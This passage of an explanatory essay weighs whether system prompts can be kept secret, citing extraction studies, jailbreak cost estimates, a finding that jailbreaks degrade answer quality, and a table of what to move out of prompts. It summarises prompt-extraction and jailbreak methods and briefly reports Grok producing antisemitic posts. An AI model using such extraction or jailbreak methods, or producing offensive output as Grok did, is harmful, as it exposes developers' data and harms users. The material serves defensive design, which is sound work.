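xAI's public repository had a worse gap. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that the instruction about offending people, which xAI partly blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts, appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. He recommended that the repository update itself whenever xAI changed a prompt, because the manual process had clearly failed. A partly published prompt still has a hidden part, and people will keep trying to extract it.

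Publishing the prompt also lets competitors copy it and shows attackers the rules. Copying probably matters little to Anthropic or xAI, because a competitor with the prompt still doesn't have the model. It would also matter little to Northmoor, because another rail company has its own timetables and refund policy. Copying could do the most harm to a developer whose whole product is a clever prompt on a model that anyone can rent.

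### Whether imperfect secrecy is worth defending

OWASP advises developers not to consider the system prompt a secret. Zheng and colleagues conclude from their own extractions that prompt secrecy "is not achievable with current technology". *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), from the same year, supports them. It tested a broad range of commercial models by putting a random 16-character secret in the system prompt, with an explicit instruction to protect it, and then attacking each model adaptively. Eight in ten models leaked the secret.

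Developers who sell applications have reason to resist this advice. *PSM* calls the prompt the "secret sauce" that distinguishes a specialised product from its underlying general model. Nayan and colleagues likewise treat prompts as proprietary assets, but they claim only that AdvGuard reduces measured leakage, not that it guarantees confidentiality. A large reduction may be worthwhile for a developer who can't move the valuable text out of the prompt.

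The two positions are less opposed than they sound. Zheng and colleagues are right that no current defence can guarantee secrecy, and a password needs that guarantee. But a commercial prompt can benefit from a defence that only makes copying harder.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates in dollars what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on most questions in a subject. The simulated attacker tries each candidate on a few questions, drops those that fail too often, and tests the rest on about a hundred more. The estimate depends mainly on the price of each attempt and on how common working jailbreaks are. Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for extracting system prompts, but the approach would be easy to adapt.

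Zhang and colleagues' attack cost less than a dollar per prompt on an undefended GPT-4. If a defence made it 200 times more expensive, copying a thousand small applications would cost up to $200,000 instead of $1,000, and the attacker would probably give up. But a competitor would readily pay $200 for a single prompt that had taken a team months to write. If the first attacker posts the prompt online, others can get it for free.

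Making a prompt more expensive to copy therefore protects it best when few people want it, or when it changes so often that old copies soon lose their value. Keeping the defence's design secret can also help a little, as it did for MELON in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

Anthropic's tests suggest that jailbreaking can also make a model's answers less accurate. When two jailbreaks made Claude Opus 4 work with split-up requests and disguised answers, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A jailbreaker who wants expert help therefore gets much worse answers. The drop probably matters less to an extraction attacker, because the model only has to copy text rather than reason about chemistry.

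What the developer should do depends on what the prompt contains:

| Content of the prompt | Which side is right | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access keys | Treat it as public | Move them to a program outside the model |
| Spending limits and permissions | Treat it as public | Enforce them in code, and delete them from the prompt where possible |
| Private documents and personal details | Treat it as public | Remove them, or supply only what the current user may see |
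| Rules for recognising attacks | Mostly treat it as public | Make sure the service stays safe when attackers know them |
| Wording, examples and workflows that a competitor could copy | Secrecy has some value | Defend them in proportion to their commercial worth |

In the first three rows, a single leak can do the full damage, and the developer has a better place to keep the content. A defence that works 99% of the time is therefore a poor substitute for moving the content there.

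It is harder to decide where to put rules for recognising attacks. Hiding a rule may slow an attacker down, but they can learn much of it by testing the service.

The developer can't remove all the commercially valuable wording from the prompt, but can sometimes divide it. If a travel planner works in five steps, ordinary code can give the model only the instructions for the current step, so one successful extraction reveals only that step's instructions. An attacker who went through all five steps could still collect the rest. Keeping the prompt secret mainly protects its details, because programs such as output2prompt can infer its general content from the model's ordinary answers.

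### When to use a static defence, an updated one or neither

Once Northmoor has moved its keys and refund limits out of the prompt, the prompt contains only a name, a friendly manner and directions for looking up timetables, none of which needs defending. Northmoor could publish the text or not worry about who reads it. It could also remove the filter that blocked 200 passengers a day, unless it needs the filter for something else.

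A simple static defence makes sense for a prompt of modest commercial value whose loss the company could survive. A secrecy instruction and a filter for long word-for-word copies take a day or so to set up and need little attention afterwards. They will stop some casual copying, particularly on models that follow such instructions well. The company should rerun a fixed list of attacks when it changes the model, mainly to check that the defence still works at all. The danger is that a developer starts to trust the defence and puts something sensitive back into the prompt.

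Keeping a defence updated is worth the expense when each successful attack does new harm and the company can't remove what attackers want. For example, Anthropic can't remove all chemistry knowledge from Claude without making it less useful to students, and OpenAI can't stop Atlas from reading web pages.

Few system prompts meet that test. Sangfor's manual process may have taken 120 to 360 hours a month, which at an assumed £40 an hour would cost £4,800 to £14,400 a month, excluding computing costs. Keeping the prompt secret would have to earn the developer more than this. The prompt would also have to change often enough for the next version to be worth protecting after the current one leaked.

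Most developers who want an updated defence will do better to buy one, because a supplier can spread the cost over many customers. David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to look for suppliers who explain how they reduce it. Attackers also have more reason to study a shared filter, because a method that gets past it at one company may work at all the others.
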